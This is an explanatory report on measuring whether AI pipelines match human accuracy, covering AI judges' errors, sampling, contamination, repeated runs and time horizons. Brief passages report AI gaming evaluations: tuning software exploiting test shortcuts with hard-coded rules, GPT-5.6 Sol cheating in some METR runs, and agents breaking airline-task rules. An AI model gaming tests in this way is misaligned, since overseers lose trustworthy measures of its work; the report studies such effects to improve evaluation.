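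An agent's score can depend heavily on the evidence its judge receives. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench, another test of computer use, rose from 45.1% to 85.0% when the judge could read commands and software output as well as screenshots. They conclude that judging from screenshots alone underestimates such agents. However, the higher figure also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempts.

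The largest errors occurred on the Remote Labor Index, where people normally decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the AI's and the freelancer's files and makes the same decision. It adjusted how readily the judge passed work until the judge's pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the 3.3% that people had given them. Then it applied the judge to two newer models:

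| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's figures are 2.9 and 2.3 times the human ones. With other reasonable settings, they were about 3 times the human figures for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 times for Opus 4.8.

The Center for AI Safety explains that grading this work takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open a project in professional software, operate the software competently and inspect the result as a client would. Current agents do this poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge that looks only at the picture will miss this.

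The judge also wrongly passed a larger share of failures as the models improved. It passed only about 3% of all the earlier models' projects, so it can't have wrongly passed much more than 3% of their failures. For GPT-5.5, it must have wrongly passed at least 12% of the failures, even if it passed every success. The newer models' failures probably looked more like finished work. A judge's error rates therefore depend on the work it grades, and an audit of the judge on last year's model may not hold for this year's.

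The judge nevertheless ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be identical). Its extra passes went mainly to the newer models, which were better than the earlier ones. But it scored the two new models almost equally. People passed a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's, while the judge passed only 5% more. Such a judge can help a company choose between very different pipelines, but its scores can't show whether the chosen one matches human accuracy.

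### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the company knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the score. It needs two figures, which it gets by having people grade a sample of the same outputs. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. The observed pass rate combines correct outputs that the judge passes with incorrect ones that it passes by mistake:

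observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity passes 30% of a pipeline's outputs. The true pass rate is then (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 188 are correct, and the judge passes 178 of them along with 122 of the 812 incorrect ones. Without human review, 41% of the 300 approved outputs would be wrong.

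*SALUS* used this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate the share of faulty database tasks, because its AI checkers also make mistakes. In one sample of 200 tasks that people had labeled, the checkers caught 86% of the faulty tasks but also flagged 9% of the sound ones.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the two error rates. If people measured the judge's specificity on just 100 incorrect outputs, its 95% interval would run from about 77% to 91%, and the true pass rate in the example could be from 9% to 24%. Error rates from a different kind of work can be even more misleading. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* corrected AI judges' results with error rates from other sets of images, the estimates ranged from 42% to 87%. With error rates based on human labels for the images being judged, the estimate was 48%.

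The correction requires a lot of human grading when the pipeline is nearly as accurate as the clerks. If the pipeline gets 97% of invoices right, the judge in the example passes 92.6%. Changing the assumed sensitivity from 95% to 96% lowers the corrected accuracy from 97% to 95.8%, a drop larger than the one-point non-inferiority margin. People would have to grade about 7,300 correct invoices to estimate the sensitivity to within half a point. The company needs only 4,570 invoices from each side to compare the pipeline with the clerks, so it might as well have people grade the whole test.

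The company can avoid much of this work if the same judge grades both the clerks' and the pipeline's invoices with their source hidden. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, an error in the estimated sensitivity largely cancels out. The true shortfall is then the observed shortfall divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.80 here, so an observed shortfall of 0.8 points means a true shortfall of one point. Because the judge's errors shrink the observed shortfall and add noise, the company needs about 16,800 invoices from each side instead of 4,570, but AI grading is cheap enough that this may be acceptable.

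The comparison still fails if the judge treats the two sides differently. If it passes 96% of the pipeline's correct invoices but only 95% of the clerks', the pipeline gains almost a full point in the observed scores. This could happen if the pipeline's records are neater or its explanations more fluent. People therefore need to grade a sample of passed and failed invoices from both sides without seeing the judge's verdicts.

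## Whether the test inputs resemble those met in use

Even with perfect grading, a test measures accuracy only on the kinds of cases it contains. Suppose the invoice pipeline gets 99% of routine invoices right but only 60% of unusual ones, such as credit notes, foreign-currency invoices and handwritten bills. If 5% of the company's invoices are unusual, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or 97%, which matches the clerks. If 20% are unusual, accuracy falls to 91%, and the pipeline gets about 880 invoices a month wrong instead of about 300. The difference comes entirely from the input distribution, which is the mix of common and rare cases the pipeline receives in use.

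### Drawing the sample

The company first has to define which cases the claim covers, for example every supplier invoice that arrived in the past twelve months. Ordinary records may leave out difficult cases. The ledger lists only invoices that the clerks approved, so a sample from it would contain none of the forgeries they caught. A log of everything that reached the inbox or the post room would include those forgeries, and a full year of entries would cover seasonal work.

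The company then draws invoices at random from that log. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 unusual invoices. If the pipeline got 30 of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on unusual invoices would run from 46% to 72%. The company can narrow that interval by oversampling unusual invoices. If it tested 200 of them and 800 routine ones, the same 60% accuracy on the unusual invoices would give an interval of 53% to 67%.

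The raw score on this second sample would be 91%, which is too low for a company where only 5% of invoices are unusual. The company therefore reweights the results, multiplying the accuracy on each kind of case by that kind's share of live work:

accuracy in use = (share of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

This brings the estimate back to 97%. The 95% interval is about 0.7 points either way, compared with 1.0 for the simple random sample, because the company tests more of the invoices whose results are hardest to predict. The same method works for cases where errors are expensive. A company might test every invoice above $50,000, report the accuracy on those separately, and weight them by their true share of all invoices in the overall figure.

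Few academic benchmarks sample this way. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their test items, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers small enough to work with by hand, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model handles larger ones. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published elsewhere, so its percentages may not apply to newer tests of professional work.

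### Cases cleaned or discarded beforehand

Test designers often remove blurred scans, incomplete records and disputed cases because these are hard to grade. *Large Language Models for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Chronic Liver Diseases*, a systematic review, describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4 judged how far scarring had advanced in 59 liver biopsies. It was 81% accurate on selected images, comparable to expert pathologists, but only 54% accurate on random parts of the biopsies. The 81% therefore applies only to a workflow in which someone, or other software, first finds a suitable image.

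The best protection against results inflated by dropping difficult cases is to count every case. If a seller discards 10% of invoices as unreadable and reports 98% accuracy on the rest, accuracy on all invoices could be anywhere from 88.2% to 98.2%, depending on how many of the discarded ones the pipeline would have processed correctly.

A designer who has to drop cases from a test should check whether the remaining ones are easier. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) required programming tasks whose descriptions contained particular kinds of information, and only 381 of 1,229 qualified. It compared the kept and dropped tasks by how often AI solved them, how large the human fixes were and which projects they came from, and found that the kept tasks were no easier.

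A benchmark can also leave out whole kinds of work. GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, excludes tasks that involve extensive unwritten knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. Paying an invoice can involve all four, for instance when a clerk phones a sole trader to confirm new bank details and then enters them in the accounting system.

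### Requests more complete than in life

Benchmark tasks usually come with clearer instructions than people give at work. Kim and colleagues compared 718 requests that programmers typed to AI coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

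The researchers then rewrote the 381 tasks to match the real requests, without changing the underlying problems. The average success rate of seven models fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. Missing information caused most of the drop. For bug fixes, stating the expected behavior raised success by about eight points, while including steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. An informal tone also had little effect. Each agent had to work from a single message, so an agent that could ask the programmer questions might recover some of the loss. GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval when its instructions were shortened.

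The gap can be much larger when members of the public supply the information. The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

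When the researchers gave the chatbots the written scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbots alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

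The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, often because people had not described their symptoms fully. In 16 of 30 conversations analysed closely, the first message left out necessary information. People also often failed to include the chatbot's correct suggestions in their own answers. Incomplete descriptions are the more relevant problem for a pipeline that acts without a person, because it still depends on what people tell it but nobody has to interpret its advice. Doctronic's system in Utah, for example, has to ask patients about side effects and other medicines.

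The study ran from August to October 2024, and current models may be much better at asking for missing details. The finding about test design is less likely to be out of date. The researchers also ran the test with GPT-4o playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results on a scenario were unrelated to real people's results on it. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions also predicted real people's results poorly. A seller who tests a product on simulated customers therefore needs to check the results against those from real customers.

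*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors normally close this gap by taking a patient's history. It cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A written case already includes the history, so a model that reads it skips a large part of the job. To test the whole job, evaluators have to give the pipeline what it would receive in use, such as the patient's own words or the supplier's original email and attachments.

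### Test answers in the training data

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their human-written fixes come from public software projects. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone.

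Such knowledge can help a model pass tests that it could not pass by skill. The tests for one task required a setting named "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

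In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how much contamination raises scores. They checked whether a model could complete distinctive snippets of a project's code, which suggests that the project was in its training data, and whether the human fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. When they removed the tasks that met both conditions, the success rates of the ten leading systems on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value (from 50% to below 40%, for example). The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so contamination appears to explain much less of newer systems' success. Some of the drop may have occurred because the removed tasks were easier.

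Tests of whether a model remembers a benchmark need a comparison group, because models can also guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file to change up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks, and up to 53% on tasks from other projects. Only the difference suggests memory of the benchmark. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts reveal a task description piece by piece, without showing the model any of the project's files, and check whether it produces details it has not yet been shown. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes other precautions, including rewriting the task descriptions and comparing successful AI solutions with the original human ones. A close match could indicate copying, but the model may have relevant memory even without one.

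A company's own invoices are unlikely to be in a public model's training data, but the correct answers can still leak into a test. The scan of an old invoice might include the clerk's stamp showing the account code. A pipeline that searches past records might find the ledger entry for the invoice it is supposed to code. *Cross-Context Verification* reports a similar problem in software, where one manual review found that 32.67% of successful AI fixes involved a solution already in the task description or comments.

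The simplest protection is for the company to freeze the pipeline and its models, then test it on invoices that arrive afterwards, with access only to the records that existed when each one arrived. Where this would take too long, the company can use privately written tasks, but these offer protection only until someone publishes them. For example, OpenAI's experts wrote the GDPval tasks privately, but OpenAI then released the requests and reference files for the 220 graded tasks.

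### Tuning the pipeline on the test set

Developers can also fit a pipeline to a test without any leak, by adjusting the prompts until the score improves. Part of the improvement is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 500 invoices, and each version is truly 96% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 97.5% on average.

Tuning can also build the test's quirks into the pipeline. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied software that automatically rewrites the prompts, tools and code around a model to raise its score on a set of tasks. They divided each gain into three parts:

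- To measure the effect of shortcuts, they disabled any parts of the tuned pipeline that exploited peculiarities of the test, and recorded how far the score fell.
- To measure the effect of extra computing, they gave the original pipeline as much computing as the tuned one used, for example by letting it answer several times and take a majority vote.
- The remainder is the most that genuine improvement could account for.

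In the 21 settings with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for genuine improvement. In one setting on a mathematics test, the score rose by 51.4 points. About 40 of those points came from shortcuts and about six from extra computing, which left about six. In another setting, a pipeline for household tasks in a simulated home reached 100% without using its language model. The tuning software had written 503 lines of fixed rules, including a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object.

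Searching for shortcuts is not enough to prevent this. In two programming settings, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts, yet the tuned pipeline did worse than the original on tasks not used in the tuning. The company therefore needs a sealed test set, which someone other than the developer keeps and uses once, after the pipeline is final. If the developer sees which invoices the pipeline got wrong and tries again, the set is no longer sealed.

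Tuning can still produce gains that carry over to new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned an agent's prompts on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others that shared no topics with them. Its score on the 500 rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 but far too large to be chance.

If the claim covers other companies, the sealed set needs to include their invoices too. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a two-phase test in which researchers tune an agent on one set of tasks and later add new ones. GEPA, an automatic prompt-tuning method, produced strong gains on the first set, but those gains carried over poorly once the new tasks were added.

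### Change over time

A sound test can go out of date even if nobody changes the pipeline. Suppliers redesign their invoices, tax rates change, and fraudsters look for forgeries that get through. Such change over time is called drift. For example, if the company expands abroad and unusual invoices rise from 5% to 20% of the total, accuracy falls from 97% to 91%, even though the pipeline handles both usual and unusual invoices as well as before.

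A model's knowledge also goes out of date. Wu and colleagues note that models trained on old code tend to use functions that programmers have since abandoned. An invoice pipeline could similarly apply last year's tax rate to thousands of invoices before anyone noticed.

Testing on later-dated cases reveals drift if the company compares results from different periods. If the pipeline's accuracy on invoices falls from 97% in the first quarter to 96% in the second and 95% in the third, the average of 96% is too optimistic a forecast for the fourth. But a test on only the latest quarter's invoices may miss seasonal ones, so the company has to test invoices from each new season as they arrive.

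The company can track changes in the mix of invoices with little work, by counting how many of each kind arrive and reweighting the old results. Detecting changes in accuracy on a given kind requires fresh checks. If accountants check 200 random invoices a month, they should find about six errors while the pipeline is 97% accurate and about 18 if it falls to 91%. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off by chance in about 2% of months and would catch a fall to 91% more than 90% of the time. It would usually miss a fall of one point, the margin used in the earlier examples, because detecting that takes thousands of invoices.

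### Tasks kept because AI fails them

The selection problems described so far mostly make AI look better than it is. Benchmark builders often introduce the opposite bias by keeping tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark that every model passes can't show which model is best.

For example, a builder might test a new pipeline on only the 300 invoices, out of 10,000, that an old pipeline got wrong. If the new one gets 120 of them right, it scores 40%. If it also gets the other 9,700 right, its accuracy on all the invoices is 98.2%, higher than the clerks'. The 40% is useful for measuring progress on difficult invoices but almost no use for estimating accuracy on the average one.

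Mercor's accounting tasks, which Barton compares to exam questions for top students, came from this kind of process. An ordinary month's accounts may not contain so many traps at once, so a low AI score on these tasks doesn't show that AI fails at ordinary accounting.

Selecting tasks that models fail also selects faulty tasks, because a model fails whenever the answer key is wrong. When OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model could not solve consistently, it found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A benchmark made up of only those difficult tasks would therefore have been mostly faulty, even though the 82 are only 16% of the whole benchmark.

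Difficult cases still belong in a test, as long as the evaluator selects them by a rule that does not depend on the pipeline's results and reweights them afterwards. The rule could be "all credit notes", for example, but not "all invoices that the last version got wrong".

### How much work the benchmarks cover

For many jobs, no benchmark resembles the work closely enough to be worth reweighting. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists each occupation's tasks, and researchers use it to measure how much of that work a benchmark involves. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's 220 graded tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for its occupations, or 14%. The share is higher for broader categories, at 25 of 35 skills and 26 of 41 types of work activity. A seller could accurately say that GDPval covers 71% of skills, although most of the specific tasks are missing.

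Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* combines 29 benchmarks and counts an O*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts involve it. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Benchmarks cover much of lawyers' work, for example, but hardly any of the work of legal secretaries or court clerks.

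These figures probably understate coverage. Mercor indexed only some benchmarks, limited the number for each group of jobs, and left out those that leading models have nearly mastered, which may cover the tasks that AI does best. Mercor also sells benchmark tasks, so it benefits if buyers see gaps, though it describes the results as provisional and lists the limits of its index.

Even when a task is covered, there may be little evidence of how accurately the pipeline does it. One O*NET task for lawyers is to prepare and review legal documents "such as wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases, and contracts". Mercor would count this task as covered if it had five prompts about leases, but a law firm would learn almost nothing from them about the pipeline's accuracy on wills. If the firm wanted to automate wills, it would have to test the pipeline on a random sample of its own.

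## Repeated runs and reworded inputs

Most tests run each case once. If the company ran the same invoices through the unchanged pipeline the next day, some results that were right the first time might be wrong.

One cause is deliberate randomness. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

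At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues name several causes. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks. One changed token might make the pipeline look up a different record, which affects every later step.

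### At least once, or every time

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

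Suppose two pipelines both average 90% accuracy. The steady one always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic one succeeds on each task in 90% of runs.

| | Steady pipeline | Erratic pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |

These are the two extremes. With independent attempts, any pipeline that is 90% accurate on average has a pass^5 between 59% and 90%.

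The seller of the erratic pipeline could truthfully advertise 99.999%. That figure would be relevant if something could reliably pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics, but an unattended invoice pipeline has no way to identify which of five proposed payments is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a pass@4 above 90% on every corrected set of problems. It adds that the average over the four attempts better reflects a single attempt's reliability.

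The steady pipeline is easier to run unattended, provided the company can recognise the cases it fails on. If it fails on all credit notes and nothing else, the company can send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the pipeline. The erratic pipeline's errors can fall on any invoice, so no rule about the input will separate them.

If the company can't recognise the failures in advance, the erratic pipeline is easier to fix. The company can run it five times on each invoice and take the majority answer, which is right at least 99.1% of the time if the errors are independent. Voting doesn't help the steady pipeline, which gives the same wrong answer every time. Voting takes five times as much computing and has to finish before any payment goes out. It works best for results that are easy to compare, such as an amount or an account code.

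The company processes each invoice once, so either pipeline gets 1,000 of 10,000 invoices wrong, and a pass^5 of 59% doesn't mean that 41% of payments are wrong. The clerks' 97% is their accuracy on a single attempt, so comparing it with a pipeline's pass^5 would be unfair. If the clerks have a 97% chance of getting each invoice right, their pass^5 is 86%.

Consistency matters apart from accuracy when people in the same situation should get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Even if the airline could afford the errors, it might have to explain to one customer why another got a refund.

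### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divide it into four dimensions and use 12 measures in all:

- **Consistency** is how similar repeated runs are. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Other measures compare the actions the agent takes and the resources it uses.
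- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. It is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts success. The main measure is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- **Safety** is 1 minus the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

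The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

The steady pipeline has an outcome consistency of 1 and the erratic one 0.64. A pipeline that fails every task also scores 1, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy. Using five runs per task overstates consistency. If an agent succeeds at random half the time, its true consistency is 0, but five runs give 0.2 on average.

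The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench. Each agent did every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported it. To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after each task.

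Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Agents usually took similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

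Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but many did worse when the instructions were paraphrased, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. The newest models did modestly better. The robustness formula may exaggerate small drops, because bad luck on the paraphrases lowers the score but good luck can't raise it above 1. The effect of rewording may also depend on the kind of work, since Kim and colleagues found that an informal tone made little difference to programming agents.

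An invoice pipeline's instructions stay the same, but one supplier may write "net 30" and another "payable within 30 days". The company can test whether wording affects the results by rewording a sample of invoices without changing the correct result. It should also rerun the original invoices, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the wording.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. This makes an agent's average confidence more believable, but doesn't necessarily help find its errors. A pipeline that gets 90% of invoices right and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated and would score a respectable 0.91 on predictability, but its confidence wouldn't show which invoices are wrong.

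Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. It generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that wants to rely on a pipeline's confidence ratings therefore has to test discrimination on its own cases.

The newest models broke far fewer of tau-bench's rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error that matters most in paying invoices.

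### Would better models make this redundant?

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic pipelines do. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a model that is always right would also be consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

The objection is stronger for narrow workflows than for a benchmark such as GAIA. If a pipeline is 99% accurate on average and its runs are independent, its outcome consistency is at least 0.96 and its pass^5 at least 95%. A pipeline that has matched careful clerks therefore can't be very erratic on the test cases, but it could still be less accurate when the inputs are reworded.

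The study also has several limitations. It tested only one agent design on each of two benchmarks, and other designs might be more or less reliable. An AI judge assessed the safety violations. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and for creative work such as brainstorming, variation between runs may be desirable. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

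### Requiring every answer to be right

Some newer benchmarks make consistency their main score. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced a test of 80 questions that an analyst might answer from spreadsheets and documents. For one question, described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the agent has to work out California's Medicaid spending on medical transport from expenditure reports. Each agent tries every question five times, and the main score, pass^5, counts only the questions it gets right all five times.

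In the August results, two models had the same average accuracy but different consistency. Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were both right on 64% of single attempts, but Opus 5 got 54% of the questions right all five times (its pass^5) and Gemini only 41%. Gemini got 81% right at least once, so its success varied between runs on about 40% of the questions. A model with a 64% chance of success on every attempt at every question would have a pass^5 of about 11%, while a model that succeeded on the same 64% of questions every time would have a pass^5 of 64%. Opus 5 was close to the top of that range, and Gemini was only slightly above the middle.

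In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass^5 by December, at 62.5% (50 of 80 questions). With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 72%. Other models led on the other measures, so a seller could choose the one that suits its model. Inkling 2 Small was right on 71.3% of single attempts, and Inkling 2 Mini solved 91.3% of the questions at least once.

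Astra's single-attempt accuracy wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 70.5%, the third-best figure. At least 29.5% of its attempts failed, which is too many for unattended analysis even if each question is asked only once. Most of these failures recurred across runs. On the questions it didn't solve every time, Astra was right in at most about 21% of attempts, so a majority vote would rarely have produced the correct answer.

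In August, Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model chose a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck to it. Repeated failures are consistent with this finding, since a spreadsheet label that misleads a model once will probably do so again.

Models can also be inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 elementary questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

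The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%, when a family of question variants counted as solved only if the model was consistently right across variants and repeated tries. All five could solve every family at least once, so the lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than inability.

The researchers chose the original questions partly because at least one of five models had failed each one at least once in four tries, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The results are also changing quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the preceding six months.

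The results are still relevant to a company that scans paper invoices, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. But Kelly and colleagues tested single answers without tools, while an invoice pipeline can catch some misread digits by checking whether the lines add up to the total.

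### Time horizons

Another measure of reliability is the length of task an AI agent can be expected to complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the time horizon and measures it by how long a human expert takes. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need only minutes.

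METR pays experts to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The latest model with a published figure is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists these values, with 95% intervals in brackets:

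| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |

Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure of either difference. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Newer models are even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the 50% estimate was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

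Neither threshold is high enough for unattended use. A pipeline that succeeds 80% of the time would get 2,000 of the company's 10,000 invoices wrong each month, compared with the clerks' 300. At 50%, it would get 5,000 wrong. The horizon also doesn't compare the AI's accuracy with people's, because METR uses human times to measure task difficulty and takes them only from successful attempts.

A time horizon also doesn't distinguish consistent agents from erratic ones. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would need to know which of its tasks belonged to each group.

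METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, in that they are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that software can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Experts who already know a project would probably finish faster than those METR timed, who came to each task with little background. A three-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do three hours of an experienced employee's work.

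METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which allows a rough extrapolation. If the curve for Mythos Preview kept its shape, the model would reach 97% success on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes, and 99% on tasks that take about three. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the published ones, so newer models may do better. But these are forecasts about software tasks, and a company can measure its pipeline's accuracy on invoices directly.

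## Analysing the errors: severity, visibility and escalation

Accuracy rates count every error equally. Suppose the company tests its pipeline on 5,000 invoices and the graders mark 50 as wrong, an error rate of 1%, while the clerks get 3% wrong. The pipeline could still be the worse choice if a few of its errors are very expensive, or if the graders missed many others.

### Collecting and classifying the errors

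The analysis needs all 50 failures and a random sample of the 4,950 invoices that passed, since some of those may be wrong too. If accountants thoroughly recheck 300 of the passed invoices and find two errors, scaling up to all 4,950 suggests that the graders missed 33 errors, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 119. Including those 33 raises the pipeline's estimated error rate from 1% to about 1.7%. Even if the accountants found no errors, the graders could have missed about 50.

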